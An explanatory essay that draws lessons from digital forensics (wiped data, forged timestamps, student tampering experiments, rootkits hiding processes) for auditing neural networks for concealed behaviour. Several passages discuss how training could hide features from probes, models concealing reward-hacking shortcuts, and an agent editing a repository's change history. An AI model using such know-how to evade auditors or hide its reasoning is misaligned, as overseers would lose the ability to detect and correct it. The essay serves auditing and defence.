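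The basic response is to search the whole disk image, sector by sector, whether or not the index lists a file there. Examiners then need ways to recognise data without a file name. *Using purpose-built functions and block hashes* (Garfinkel, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) explored hashing small blocks instead of whole files. An examiner hashes each block of a known file and every block on the disk, then looks for matches. A match can show that part of the file is on the drive even if the rest is gone, as long as the block is distinctive, since a block of zeros would match many innocent files.

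File carving relies on the structure of a file type, so it works on files nobody has seen before. But *Deleted file fragment dating by analysis of allocated neighbors* (2019) notes that recovering a complete file is often infeasible if its pieces are scattered and impossible if part of it has been overwritten. A remnant as small as one sector can still help reconstruct a timeline, and the paper's method dates such remnants from the files stored next to them.

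Encrypted data have no recognisable structure, and that is itself a clue. Examiners can measure the entropy of a stretch of data,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of bytes with value *i*. *H* is 0 if every byte is the same and 8 if all 256 possible values are equally common. Encrypted data come close to 8, but so do compressed files such as photos and videos, so a high value only tells the examiner where to look more closely.

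### Wiped data

A wiping program overwrites clusters instead of just marking them as free, so neither the index nor carving can retrieve the contents. Examiners usually can't recover the overwritten data, so they look for signs of the overwriting and for copies the program missed.

One sign of wiping is unusual entropy in a disk's free space. On a well-used disk, that space normally holds a mix of old text, pictures and program code, so its entropy varies from place to place. Overwriting with a fixed value produces long stretches with an entropy of 0, while random values produce stretches near 8. Schneider and colleagues describe a simple linear classifier, by Savoldi and colleagues, that separates wiped sectors from standard ones. This sign is weaker on solid-state drives, which may zero deleted blocks automatically.

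Examiners can also find signs of wiping in the file system's log, because a wiping program has to write to the file and programs do this in different ways. *Identification of data wiping tools* (2023) studied 12 commonly used programs on ReFS, a newer Microsoft file system, and found that the codes in the log varied with the program. In *De-Wipimization*, Oh, Park and Kim trained a machine-learning model on NTFS transactions to identify which files someone had wiped, with which program and to which erasure standard. Researchers have to update these signatures as file systems change. Earlier researchers had worked out the ReFS codes only up to version 3.4, so the team studying version 3.7 first had to analyse the new ones.

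Wiping programs also leave traces outside the file system's own records. *A reference database of Windows artifacts* catalogued these traces by testing 10 programs and checking 13 kinds of Windows record. Each program ran on its own virtual machine, which makes it possible to attribute a trace to a particular program. On Android phones, *Forensic analysis and evaluation of file wiping applications* found evidence that wiping apps had run and of what they had wiped. One app only deleted files, so an examiner could recover them.

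Okoye and colleagues conclude that concealment on phones tends to displace evidence instead of erasing it. They collected 93 observations of leftover evidence from 18 studies. The evidence was in an app's private storage in 51.6% of the observations and in the operating system's storage in another 29.0%. For example, many apps keep messages in a database that first writes changes to a separate file, the write-ahead log, and deleted WhatsApp messages that common forensic tools missed have survived there. The review can't be used to estimate how often wiping fails, because it counted leftover evidence but not wiping attempts.

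Even a clear trace of wiping has limited value as evidence. It can show that someone erased data, and sometimes the file's name, but rarely what the file contained. People also wipe drives for ordinary reasons, such as preparing to sell a computer.

### Falsified timestamps

Falsified timestamps leave a file readable but mislead the examiner about the order of events. The simplest checks compare a file's eight timestamps with each other. For example, its creation time should not be later than its last access. Palmbach and Breitinger (2020), in *Artifacts for Detecting Timestamp Manipulation in NTFS on Windows and Their Reliability*, also mention a program that set the last seven digits of every timestamp to zero, which would happen by chance in about one timestamp in ten million. But round timestamps can have innocent causes. The older FAT file system records modification times only to the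 nearest two seconds, so a file copied from a FAT memory stick may have one.

These rules fail against a forger who knows and follows them. The transaction log is more useful because it keeps a file's timestamps from before and after a change. *Forensic Detection of Timestamp Manipulation for Digital Forensic Investigation* compared existing methods and found those based on NTFS journals the most effective. But the log has limited space, so it may no longer cover the period in question.

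Palmbach and Breitinger therefore added four more sources: the change journal, shortcuts, event logs and the files in which Windows records that a program ran. They then tested whether these sources would survive a user trying to alter or delete them, and none did. They argue for using many sources because each one gives the examiner another chance to find a mistake the user made.

Some of the most useful sources contain no times. *Beyond timestamps* (Dreier, Vanini and colleagues, 2024) uses "implicit timing information", such as the line numbers in a log file or the row numbers in a database. These numbers follow the order in which the computer created the entries, and a forger may not realise they matter.

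Their example is a teaching case about an attempted homicide on the evening of 26 May 2016. The suspect said she had been watching YouTube videos at the time, and the history in her Firefox browser seemed to confirm it. The history is a database that by default gives each new row a higher number than the last. Three of its rows read:

| Row number | Recorded time of visit |
|---|---|
| 338 | 19:49:05 |
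| 373 | 19:47:26 |
| 378 | 19:47:39 |

The examiner assumes that the number and time in each row refer to the same event. The row numbers put visit 338 before visit 373, but the recorded times put it 99 seconds after, so either the row order or the recorded times must be wrong. If the row order is right, someone or something set the clock back by at least 99 seconds between the two visits.

Dreier and colleagues built a prototype that searches for such contradictions automatically. It keeps each kind of timing information on a separate timeline and links entries when they refer to the same moment or when one must have existed before the other. Any loop in the resulting order is a contradiction.

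The contradiction doesn't yet prove tampering. The examiner should check that Firefox creates a new row for each visit. If it updated an existing row on a return visit, that row would keep its low number but get a later time. The computer might also have corrected its own clock. A good next step is to check the browser's cache, where saved pages include the time from the website's server. Changing the clock on the suspect's computer would not have affected those server times.

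Willassen's *Hypothesis-Based Investigation of Digital Timestamps* formalizes this reasoning. The examiner states a hypothesis about how the clock was adjusted over time, then tests whether the stored timestamps are consistent with it. *Understanding strategies and challenges of timestamp tampering* (Vanini, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) warns that the cause of an inconsistency may remain unclear. For example, a date of 1 January 1970 may be a forgery or a Unix timestamp that a program never filled in. The paper distinguishes first-order traces, which are contradictions in the falsified data, from second-order traces, which the tampering leaves elsewhere, such as signs that someone ran a tampering tool. Finding both makes an innocent explanation less likely.

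Sequence numbers also featured in a real prosecution. In 2011, Turkish prosecutors accused the news site Odatv of being the media wing of a terrorist organisation, relying on documents that police had found on its computers. Spencer, in *Applying Anchors in Relative Time*, describes his firm's analysis of the computer of one of the journalists, Barış Pehlivan. The 11 main documents had dates from April 2010 to January 2011, but their positions in the drive's transaction log did not match. For one of them, the log read:

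| Event | Log number | Recorded time (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Windows shuts down | 637856820 | 11 February 2011, 17:18 |
| toplantı.doc created | 637868334 | 26 April 2010, 08:36 |
| Windows starts | 638168609 | 11 February 2011, 20:54 |

The document's log number indicates that it arrived on the drive on the evening of 11 February 2011, while the computer's own Windows was not running. The police raid came three days later. Spencer concluded that someone had removed the drive, connected it to another computer, copied the documents onto it with false dates and then deleted them. The order of events ruled out the malware on the computer, which other experts had blamed, as the source of these documents.

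This account comes from the firm that did the analysis, although the firm published the log numbers it based its conclusion on. The court acquitted all the defendants in April 2017. According to the European Federation of Journalists' *Turkey* (2017), the court found that the prosecutors had not provided enough evidence. That finding is compatible with Spencer's analysis but doesn't show that the court adopted it.

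Spencer's team could not look up how a normal start or shutdown appears in the log of a secondary partition like this one. They found the pattern by trial and error on Pehlivan's computer, and their tests showed that it does not apply to every Windows machine. Spencer recommends modelling each system's normal behaviour from scratch.

### How encryption became an ordinary challenge

Encryption leaves the data in place but makes them unreadable without the key. Hosgor considers it the most effective kind of anti-forensic tool because it disrupts acquisition and so prevents the later stages of an examination. Encryption was prominent in early discussions of anti-forensics, when people usually had to choose to install it.

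Once phones encrypted their storage by default, it became a technical challenge by Schneider and colleagues' criterion of intent. The default also changed the value of encryption as evidence. How much encryption should raise an examiner's suspicion depends on the ratio

P(encrypted | owner is concealing something) / P(encrypted | owner is not).

This ratio could be well above 1 when few people encrypted their data. Once nearly every phone is encrypted, it is close to 1, so the examiner learns almost nothing about the owner's intentions from the encryption, though the data are still as hard to read.

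Examiners responded mainly by looking for the same information in a readable form. They can copy the memory of a device while it is running and unlocked, or look for backups and for records held by other companies. Okoye and colleagues cite a study in which researchers recovered the PIN to decrypt Samsung's phone backups, which contain nearly all of a phone's data. Okoye and colleagues also describe Ghost, an organised-crime messaging platform that police dismantled in 2024. It ran on modified phones with self-destructing messages and remote wiping, but investigators recovered critical evidence from seized devices.

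### Inferring activity when no individual trace remains

Some activity leaves no record of its own. When an employee copies a company's files onto a personal drive, the originals don't change, and Windows doesn't even update their last-access times. *Detecting Data Theft Using Stochastic Forensics* (Grier, 2011) presents a way to detect such copying from the pattern of access times across thousands of folders.

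To copy a folder and its contents, Windows has to open each subfolder and list what's in it, which updates the subfolder's access time. In normal use, people open a few folders often and leave many untouched for months. Later activity changes the access times of the busy folders, but it can only move them forward. So weeks after the copying, the untouched folders still have access times from when it happened, and no copied subfolder has an earlier one. Grier calls this pattern a cutoff cluster.

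To measure it, he takes all the subfolders that existed before a suspected time *t*. He counts those last accessed before *t* (*B*), those last accessed in a window of about three hours from *t* (*E*), and those last accessed after that (*A*). The score is

Cluster = *E* / (*E* + *A*) if *B* = 0, and 0 otherwise.

A score of 1 means that nobody has opened any of the subfolders since the window. The result is more convincing when the sample size, *E* + *A*, is larger. Examiners can also check how many files in the folder have access times well before *t*. If tens of thousands of files do but no subfolder does, ordinary use is an unlikely explanation.

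Grier first simulated two folders, each with 1,000 items and about 100 accesses a day, and copied one on day 200. By day 300, users had opened more than half the items in both folders in the previous two weeks, but the cutoff cluster was still clearly visible in the copied folder.

He then used the method in a real investigation. The client suspected that someone had copied a particular folder 30 to 60 days earlier. That folder scored above 0.3 at about 50 days. The sample contained more than 5,000 subfolders, so over 1,500 of them still had access times from the same few hours. Three other folders scored 0 throughout the 180 days he examined. A fifth folder scored above 0.9 at about 70 days, and it turned out that someone had copied it with permission.

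Grier had not suspected the fifth folder, and its score correctly indicated copying. The method's main limitation is that it cannot distinguish authorised copying from theft. A virus scan or a command that lists every folder can also leave a similar pattern, so he treats a cluster as a reason to check other evidence, such as who was in the building that night. He considers the absence of a cluster strong evidence that nobody copied the folder.

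The method has other limits:

- It is designed for copying whole folders, so it would not detect the theft of a few files.
- Some versions of Windows don't update access times by default.
- The examiner has to exclude folders that copying would have skipped, such as restricted ones, because a single old access time sets the score to 0.
- The score is not a probability, and Grier had not yet tested the method in a blinded trial.

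### Searching a network without a list of places

An examiner can search a disk exhaustively because it has a finite number of addressable sectors, and a hidden file has to occupy some of them. A network also has a finite number of weights, and an auditor with white-box access can read them all, but the auditor doesn't know which combinations to examine. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a concept corresponds to a direction across many neurons, and there are infinitely many directions to test.

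Activations exist only for the inputs that the auditor runs, so an auditor who never runs a rare trigger may see no sign of the behaviour that depends on it. Carving is also hard to apply to activations, because nobody has a catalogue of what hidden aims look like in them.

Sparse autoencoders and NLAs give auditors a partial list of what to examine. The part of the activations they fail to reconstruct is a network's closest equivalent to unallocated space on a disk. Much of this part may be noise, but auditors who read only the tools' explanations have not searched it.

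### Comparing a model with its earlier versions

Examiners need to know what a normal system looks like to interpret signs of wiping, log patterns and cutoff clusters. Forensic researchers get this baseline from clean virtual machines, similar folders on the same drive or the system's own history. A model's developer may have a better baseline, because training usually produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights at different stages, and often sibling models, which share a starting point but received different training.

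With a checkpoint from before a stage of training and another from after it, an auditor can run the same input *x* through both and subtract the activations:

Δ*h*(*x*) = *h*_after(*x*) − *h*_before(*x*).

If the difference points in a similar direction for many unrelated inputs, training has changed something general about the model. The auditor can then examine that direction, for example by steering the earlier model along it to see what changes. This narrows the search from everything the model represents to what training changed. A series of checkpoints can also help show when a change happened, as a file system's journal does. If a change appears between two checkpoints, the developer knows which training data and rewards to investigate.

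The main difficulty is that ordinary training also changes much of the model. A disk's log lists separate changes to named files, whereas a round of training can adjust nearly every weight slightly. The same direction in the model's activations may also come to represent something different, so a probe built on the earlier checkpoint may not work on the later one. An auditor needs the measurements of representational drift that Taylor recommends to tell whether a difference between two checkpoints is unusual.

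Google's 2026 analysis of reward hacking used both kinds of baseline, although it compared written reasoning and solutions, not activations. The start of the run served as the earlier version, and the run in which the training process could not see the reasoning served as the sibling. An auditor who saw only the final model could not have known whether training had made it less open about its shortcuts.

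A comparison can fail if the baseline has the same problem as the model under audit. If someone tampered with the model before the earlier checkpoint, both versions may contain the effect, and subtracting one from the other may largely cancel it out. Siblings trained with the same flawed reward may all learn the same concealment, which would then look as normal as encryption on a phone. The most informative sibling is therefore one trained the same way but without the suspected cause, and a developer may have to train it specially.

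## How hard it is to forge consistent traces on a disk or in a network

Cases such as the Odatv prosecution suggest that forgers tend to overlook some of a computer's records. But casework can't show how often forgers succeed, because successful forgeries go undetected. In *Prudent Design Principles for Digital Tampering Experiments*, Forensic Focus' transcript of a conference talk, Janine Schneider, a forensic researcher at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, gives this as the reason for running controlled experiments. Researchers at her university had run seven such experiments by 2022.

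All seven work in much the same way. Students alter a copy of a computer's data so that it supports a false account of what happened. The researchers mix these forgeries with unaltered originals, and analysts have to tell them apart.

### Planting a web visit on a disk

In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, Freiling and Hösch (2018) gave graduate students the disk image of a Linux computer. The students had to make it look as though someone had visited a certain website and downloaded pictures during a given period. They could use any tool and change any bit while the computer was off. The scenario assumes that the forger gets to the disk before anyone computes a hash.

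Of the 14 students who answered the initial questionnaire, 13 produced a forgery and 11 analysed an image. The analysts recognised all six forgeries they received and four of the five originals. This is a very small sample. Even if forgers normally succeeded 39% of the time, all six forgeries would be caught about one time in twenty.

The one error was a false accusation by an analyst who found log entries showing that clock synchronisation was off and concluded that this couldn't happen on an untouched computer. In Forensic Focus' *How Trustworthy Is Digital Evidence?*, Hösch says that the team never found out why the entries were there, but that tampering had not caused them. The analyst had spent longer than all but one of the others, and Hösch adds that anyone who searches long enough will find something hard to explain. Auditors of neural networks should expect the same problem, because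 a network contains far more that nobody can explain than a Linux installation does.

Each of the six forgeries took less time to detect than to make. Analysts still needed 680 minutes on average to recognise a forgery, compared with 386 for an original. The longest analysis was of a forgery whose maker had deleted log files. The analyst could see that someone had tampered with the disk but had trouble proving it.

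In a second round, students could only submit a program for the researchers to run on the computer. The six students who completed this round classified every image correctly. Having less control made consistent forgeries harder to produce and easier to detect.

### Planting a connection in memory

In *Tampering with digital evidence is hard*, Schneider, Wolf and Freiling (2020) repeated the experiment with a copy of a computer's working memory, for which examiners have fewer established tools and less training. In the invented case, police suspect a man of running an illegal drugs website, seize his laptop and copy its memory. A power failure then locks the encrypted disks, so the copy is the only evidence left. Any trace in it of a connection to the website's server could be genuine, or a corrupt investigator could have planted it.

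The 23 students who forged such a trace took 927 minutes on average, almost twice the 532 minutes for disks. Afterwards, 22 students judged one image each and recognised all 12 originals and 8 of the 10 forgeries. The two students who were wrong had spent 60 and 240 minutes on the analysis, while those who detected a forgery averaged 375 minutes, so haste may explain part of the forgers' success.

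In many of the failed forgeries, data the forger had changed contradicted data the forger had left alone. One student changed the times in the list of typed commands but not the start time of the matching process. Another confused the two ends of the network connection.

The researchers tested professionals in a competition at a 2019 forensics conference, where 15 teams had 105 minutes to judge up to 40 images. The researchers kept the results of five teams that had taken part throughout and had not mostly guessed. These teams got 159 of 183 analyses right. They missed 16 of 91 forgeries and called 8 of 92 originals forged.

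Some of the errors were probably guesses. The median recorded time for the 16 missed forgeries was 8 seconds, although the software restarted the clock whenever a team reopened an image. One team's answers became more random as the deadline approached. The winning team seems to have made its only error while testing the answer box.

About half of these images were forgeries, and an error rate of 8 in 92 would produce mostly false accusations if forgery were rare. If 100 of 10,000 images were forged, for example, the same rates would produce about 82 correct accusations and 861 false ones. Examiners who expected forgery to be rare would presumably demand stronger evidence before alleging it, and would then miss more forgeries.

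The experiments don't clearly show whether extra care helps a forger. Disk forgeries that took longer to make also took longer to detect, but memory forgeries that took longer to make tended to be detected faster. Each trend is based on ten or fewer forgeries. The two students whose memory forgeries passed as genuine had spent more time on them than the others.

### Removing evidence, and two failed experiments

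In all of these experiments, the forger added something. Schneider, Düsel and colleagues (2022) instead asked students to remove the traces of a website visit, and describe how this went wrong in *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments*.

The instruction to "remove the evidence" was ambiguous. Students could reasonably ask whether wiping the whole disk counted as success, and the researchers had to change the background story partway through. They repeated the experiment with clearer instructions and two images per analyst, but differences in skill and motivation made the results hard to interpret. For example, a careless forgery might go to an expert, and a mediocre one to a student with no time to look closely. The researchers then used the task in a 2021 competition for professionals, where some teams guessed even though wrong answers lost points.

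| Experiment | Forgeries detected | Originals recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Disk, evidence added, full control | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Disk, evidence added by a program | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Memory, evidence added, students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Memory, evidence added, professionals | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
| Disk, evidence removed, first attempt | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
| Disk, evidence removed, second attempt | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
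| Disk, evidence removed, professionals | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

Across the rows combined, analysts detected 83% of forgeries that added evidence and 69% of those that removed it. A gap is plausibly harder to notice than a contradiction, but these totals are weak evidence for that because most of the data come from the two competitions. In the second, professionals were right only 63% of the time on a task where guessing would give about 50%.

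Schneider, Düsel and colleagues recommend using a few convincing forgeries, having at least two people analyse each one, and interviewing participants about their reasoning. Researchers who score audits on model organisms could do the same, since an auditor may miss a behaviour because it was well concealed or because the auditor was busy.

Their most useful finding, a qualitative one, is that forgers do better with the content of files than with metadata, the surrounding timestamps and references, because each correction to metadata tends to create another inconsistency. They suspect that a perfect forgery may be impossible once metadata is involved. Of the two best teams in the 2021 competition, one didn't believe perfect forgeries were possible, and the other thought it depended on the forger's effort.

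### Why forgers run out of time

Vanini and colleagues wanted to explain why tampering with timestamps is hard. The extended version of their paper, *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025), describes how ten graduate students tried to do it, based on their logbooks, questionnaires and three interviews. The study did not measure a detection rate.

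In this scenario, a suspect reads an email that makes clear certain pictures are illegal, then searches for them and downloads some. The students had two weeks to make it look as if he had downloaded the pictures before he knew they were illegal. They had administrator rights but had to work on the running Windows computer, as a computer's owner usually would.

A running computer keeps recording activity while the forger works. The forger therefore has to deal with both first-order traces, such as a browser history that disagrees with the browser's cache, and second-order traces, which are left by the tampering itself. Removing second-order traces leaves further traces.

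Two students ignored second-order traces, one because removing them "would continue indefinitely". Three tried to leave as few as possible. The other five also tried to remove them, round after round, and the student who went furthest found each round harder than the last. Nearly all the students checked their work, but running a program to do so also leaves traces.

Vanini and colleagues describe the students as working within a tampering budget of time and knowledge. All ten began with the application records most closely tied to the event they wanted to move, and only a few reached the file system's own records. Some left the Windows event logs alone because they didn't know how to edit them and thought deleting them would look suspicious. Students also made mistakes, and one accidentally gave every timestamp the same value.

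The students' choices indicate which records are hard to tamper with. Each student changed the time of one event and left the other alone, and they split evenly over which to change. Several avoided changing the email because the mail server might hold a true copy that they couldn't reach. Others avoided changing the browser visit because a visit leaves so many linked records, some of them in databases where the order of the rows would contradict a false time.

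Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger (2024), in *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction*, turn such considerations into a checklist. For each record, the examiner asks:

- Can the user see it?
- Does the user have permission to change it?
- Is there software on the computer that can edit it?
- Are there signs that someone used that software?
- Is it encrypted?
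- How difficult is its format to edit by hand?
- Is it regular enough to alter in bulk?

Each answer gets a score from 1 (little concern about tampering) to 3 (high concern). The scores aren't added up, because a 3 for visibility isn't equivalent to a 3 for permissions. For example, the text file in which Windows logs newly connected devices scores 3 on each of the first three questions on a home computer, but 1 on all three on a company computer where the user has no administrator rights. How well a record resists tampering therefore depends on who is trying to change it. The scores are meant to support the C-Scale, which rates evidence as stronger when several independent sources agree and are hard to alter.

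### Forgers with more resources

The forgers in these experiments were students working by hand, and none could submit a forgery to an examiner, find out what had exposed it and try again. Three of the ten students in the 2025 study came closest to getting feedback by running more thorough checks, some with forensic timeline tools or tools for detecting false timestamps. Hösch notes that full control of a disk may be realistic only for attackers such as secret services, which have the staff, experience and money to use it well.

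A dispute over Russian doping data suggests what happens when a forger has more resources. In January 2019, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) obtained a copy of the Moscow anti-doping laboratory's data. WADA (2021) says its investigation concluded that the Russian authorities had deliberately deleted and manipulated parts of the data, and that someone had planted messages to frame Grigory Rodchenkov, the laboratory's former director. According to Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, the examiners recovered old backups of the databases and compared the versions. They also looked for records out of sequence and for mismatches between database and file system times.

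WADA also had a copy of the laboratory's database that nobody in Moscow could alter, which a whistleblower had given it in 2017, as the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) records in a later case. The Russian Anti-Doping Agency disputes the findings of manipulation in the court's 2020 award and calls the assessment behind them flawed and one-sided (RUSADA, 2021). If the findings are right, even state-backed forgers left contradictions, at least in this case that came to light.

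### Whether a network holds independent records

Disk records are hard to forge consistently because separate programs write them for separate purposes, but having several records isn't enough if the forger can reach them all. *Analysis of Evidence Using Formal Event Reconstruction* (2013) describes a method that checks redundant data for inconsistencies. It notes that an attacker could defeat the method by forging or removing the redundant traces, especially on a home computer with little logging.

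*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) explains that, if the superposition hypothesis is right, a network spreads each concept over many neurons. This doesn't in itself make the concept redundant, just as storing a file in pieces across a disk doesn't create extra copies of it.

Auditors can test for redundancy by removing one direction and checking whether the information survives. If *v* is a vector of length 1, they replace the activations *h* with

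*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*,

which sets the reading along *v* to zero. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) applied this kind of test to the direction that determines which language a model writes in. Adding the direction was enough to change the language. Removing it did not completely stop the model from writing in the target language, particularly in tests with Spanish, so the information seems to be partly redundant.

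The same paper contrasts language with truthfulness, refusal and safety, which researchers can often isolate as single directions. This is discouraging because these concepts are closer to what auditors look for and may have the least backup. However, finding one direction that works doesn't rule out others, so auditors would need to run the removal test for each concept.

Some representations may be independent in a stronger sense. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) discusses cases where a model fails to connect different presentations of the same thing. For example, leading models can recite many facts when writing a Wikipedia-like passage that they can't give in answer to a question. In the extreme case, a model learns the same structure twice and stores two separate representations of it. This is the closest a network comes to two programs each keeping a log.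 Training that hid some knowledge when a model answers questions in English might leave it readable in another language or format, so auditors have a reason to test several languages and formats.

It would be unwise to count on this separation, because it is a defect that developers want to fix. Redundant representations use up a model's limited capacity, and larger models seem better at recognising that two presentations are related. Auditors may therefore have fewer independent records to compare as models improve.

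Two different probes can also read the same record. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction in which a model represents a feature can be almost at right angles to the direction in which a probe reads it. Suppose a model represents a fact by the vector *r* = (1, 0, 0), and an auditor has two probes, *p*₁ = (1, 10, 0) and *p*₂ = (1, 0, 10). Both probes give a reading of 1, since *r*·*p*₁ = *r*·*p*₂ = 1, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.01. They look unrelated, but both depend on *r* and would fail together if it disappeared. The paper also proves that representation and probe directions must closely align if all the vectors have lengths near 1, but the probes in this example are about ten times longer than *r*.

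### One training process shapes every record

There is a more basic objection to treating a network's representations as independent. A single process, training, shapes all of them. At each step it changes every weight *w* according to

*w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model did, and *η* sets the size of the step. Someone forging a disk has to know about a log to change it. Training needs no such knowledge, because the formula reaches every weight that affects the loss. If passing an inspection lowers the loss, even indirectly, training can adjust all the relevant representations together.

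Most of the obstacles that stopped the students are therefore weaker when training makes the changes than when a model with fixed weights tries to change its activations during a conversation.

| Obstacle for a disk forger | Training alters the model | The model alters its activations in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing where the traces are | Mostly absent | Present, as Claude models noticed only about 20% of planted concepts |
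| Contradictions between records | Weaker, since related features can change together | Present, as shifting one direction also shifted others |
| Traces of the tampering itself | Present if someone kept an earlier version | Absent unless someone recorded the activations |
| Limited time | Weaker, since training repeats automatically | Present, with little chance to practise |
| No feedback from the examiner | Depends on whether the inspection affects the loss | Present unless the auditor shares results |

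Tampering with a model by training it leaves something like second-order traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that further training on a narrow subject leaves readable changes in the model's activations. Changes made during long, varied training would probably be harder to pick out.

The main reply to the objection is that training must also keep the model useful. If a model's behaviour depends on some piece of information, its activations must carry that information in some form, and training that destroyed it would also destroy the behaviour. The overlap between features, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also describes, makes concealment harder still. If the activations move a distance *δ* along a direction *v*, the reading along another direction *u* changes by *δ*(*u*·*v*).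 Concealing one feature may therefore disturb others that the model needs, much as changing one timestamp on a disk can make it contradict another.

This reply is sound, but an auditor's probe can still fail. The model's later layers must be able to recover the information, but it need not stay where the probe learned to find it. A probe that stops working is therefore poor evidence that the information is gone. The auditor can train a new probe on the current model and check whether removing the direction it finds also removes the behaviour. Experiments are needed to show how much training can rearrange representations without harming performance.

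Even where the constraint does produce contradictions, auditors need to recognise them. Neale, Kennedy and Nuseibeh (2026), in *Reasoning about artefact tampering*, derive six general signs of tampering. Examiners can spot two of them by knowing the methods: traces of the tampering itself, and a known form of obfuscation such as encryption. The other four are departures from normal:

- An event has left only some of its expected traces.
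- There are fewer records than expected.
- Records have a form that normal operation wouldn't produce.
- The context of an event doesn't make sense.

An examiner can learn what is normal from a system's design. Neale and colleagues give the example of a database that numbers its rows consecutively, so a missing number exposes a deletion. Nobody designed a network's activations to follow such a rule, so auditors have to discover any regularities by measuring.

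The records most independent of a model's activations are outside the network, such as logs of the commands the model ran, the change history of a code repository, and the data and rewards used in training. As on a disk, separate programs write these records for separate purposes, and changing the model's weights doesn't change them. But a model working as an agent may have permission to edit some of them, and one of the episodes in Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview involved a repository's change history. For these records, an auditor can ask the same questions about the model's permissions and editing software that a disk examiner asks about a user's.

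## Reading computer memory when the running system may lie

The students who forged memory images worked on a copy, which could not react to them. In a real intrusion, the intruder's software may still be running when the examiner arrives, and it may control the programs the examiner normally uses to inspect the computer.

### Why examiners copy live memory

Examiners traditionally switched a computer off and copied its disks. *A Survey of Main Memory Acquisition and Analysis Techniques for the Windows Operating System* (Vömel and Freiling, 2011) explains that this can destroy a lot of evidence, because working memory usually loses its contents without power. Memory may hold the key to an encrypted disk, or a readable copy of a malicious program whose author scrambled the version on disk. It may also hold passwords and text from software that leaves little on the disk, such as a browser in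 private mode.

Memory is harder to copy than a disk because it changes constantly. Vömel and Freiling compare copying methods by atomicity, meaning that the copy shows memory as it was at a single moment, and availability, meaning that the method works on any computer and in any situation. A copy can also be incomplete, because an operating system that runs short of memory moves some of the contents to a file on the disk.

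### How a compromised system misreports

An ordinary tool lists the running programs by querying the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the list is only as reliable as the kernel. A rootkit is software that hides an intruder's presence, often from inside the kernel. Dolan-Gavitt, Srivastava and colleagues (2009) note in *Robust Signatures for Kernel Data Structures* that several large botnets (networks of hijacked computers) used rootkit techniques. In the slides for their talk, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues distinguish between changing code so that the system returns false results and changing only the data that the code reads.

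Windows keeps a list of running programs, called processes. If a rootkit removes a process from this list, the process no longer appears in Task Manager. It still runs, because Windows uses a different record to decide which program gets the processor next.

Rootkits can also interfere with memory capture. Capture software depends on operating system functions, so an intruder who controls the kernel may be able to influence what the copy contains.

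### Cross-view comparison

In a cross-view comparison, the examiner obtains the same information in two ways and treats any difference as a sign of concealment. To check for hidden processes, the examiner compares the system's own list of processes with the results of searching the raw contents of memory for anything that looks like a process record. A process found in memory but missing from the system's list may have been hidden.

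Suppose an examiner saves the system's list at 14:00:00 and then copies the memory, which takes from 14:00:10 to 14:01:30. The comparison might look like this:

| Process | In system's list | In raw scan | Times in the process record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Yes | Yes | Started 09:12 |
| Printer helper | Yes | No | No record found |
| Backup program | No | Yes | Started 14:00:40 |
| Text editor | No | Yes | Started 13:20, ended 13:55 |
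| Unknown process | No | Yes | Started 11:03, no end time |

Four of the five rows show a difference, but three of the differences probably have innocent explanations. The printer helper probably finished just after 14:00, and Windows reused the space that held its record. The backup program started after the examiner saved the list. The text editor had already closed, but nothing had overwritten its record yet. Of the four, only the unknown process should have been in both lists.

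The examiner can rule out many false alarms by saving a second list, *L*₂, after the copy is complete and focusing on processes that are in *R* but in neither *L* nor *L*₂. This would clear the backup program if it was still running, but not a process that started after the first list and ended before the second. The examiner should therefore also check the recorded times, although a rootkit may have falsified them. Repeating the comparison also helps, because timing differences are unlikely to recur for the same process.

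A better way to avoid timing errors is to take both lists from the same copy of memory. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues followed the system's list within a memory image, then scanned the whole image. The remaining timing errors come from memory changing while it is being copied, which is why atomicity matters.

If the two lists agree, either nothing is hidden or the rootkit has tampered with both sources. The comparison is therefore only useful if the second source is outside the intruder's control. One early tool, Klister, compared the process list with the records Windows uses to schedule programs, but someone later published a way to defeat it. Raw memory scans rely on neither the process list nor the scheduling records, but they have to be able to recognise a process record.

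### Robust signatures

A scanner recognises a process record by its signature, a set of conditions that the record's values must meet. People used to choose these conditions by hand. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues cite earlier work showing that changing a single bit could hide a process from all the signatures then known. The process kept running normally because Windows didn't need the value that the signatures relied on.

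Their solution was to build a signature only from values that Windows cannot do without. An intruder who changes one of these to avoid detection should crash the system or stop the hidden program from working. They found such values in three steps:

1. Profiling: they ran 20 programs on Windows XP and logged which of the 221 fields in a process record the system used. It used 72 fields with every program, 117 with only some programs and 32 with none. They kept the 72.
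2. Fuzzing, which means deliberately supplying wrong data: they paused a virtual machine, overwrote one field, resumed the machine and checked after 30 seconds whether Windows and a test program still worked. They tried four kinds of wrong data five times each, for a total of 72 × 4 × 5 = 1,440 tests.
3. Generating the signature: they took the 15 fields that had caused the most failures, collected their values from 184 genuine processes and looked for simple rules that all the values followed.

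In the fuzzing step, five fields caused a failure every time and another 12 did so in more than half of their tests, while 29 never caused one. The rules were simple, such as that the pointer to a process's threads always led to the upper half of the address space and was always a multiple of 8. A random number would satisfy both conditions one time in 16. Four of the 15 fields had the same rule, so random data would pass all four about once in 65,536 tries.

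The team compared the new signature with two existing scanners. On two test images from NIST, all three found every running process without false positives. On a third image, the team hid a process with a rootkit they had modified to evade existing signatures, and only the new scanner found it. This shows that the old signatures were easy to evade. The fuzzing results are better evidence for the new signature, because this test had only one hidden process and the rootkit was not designed to evade the new signature.

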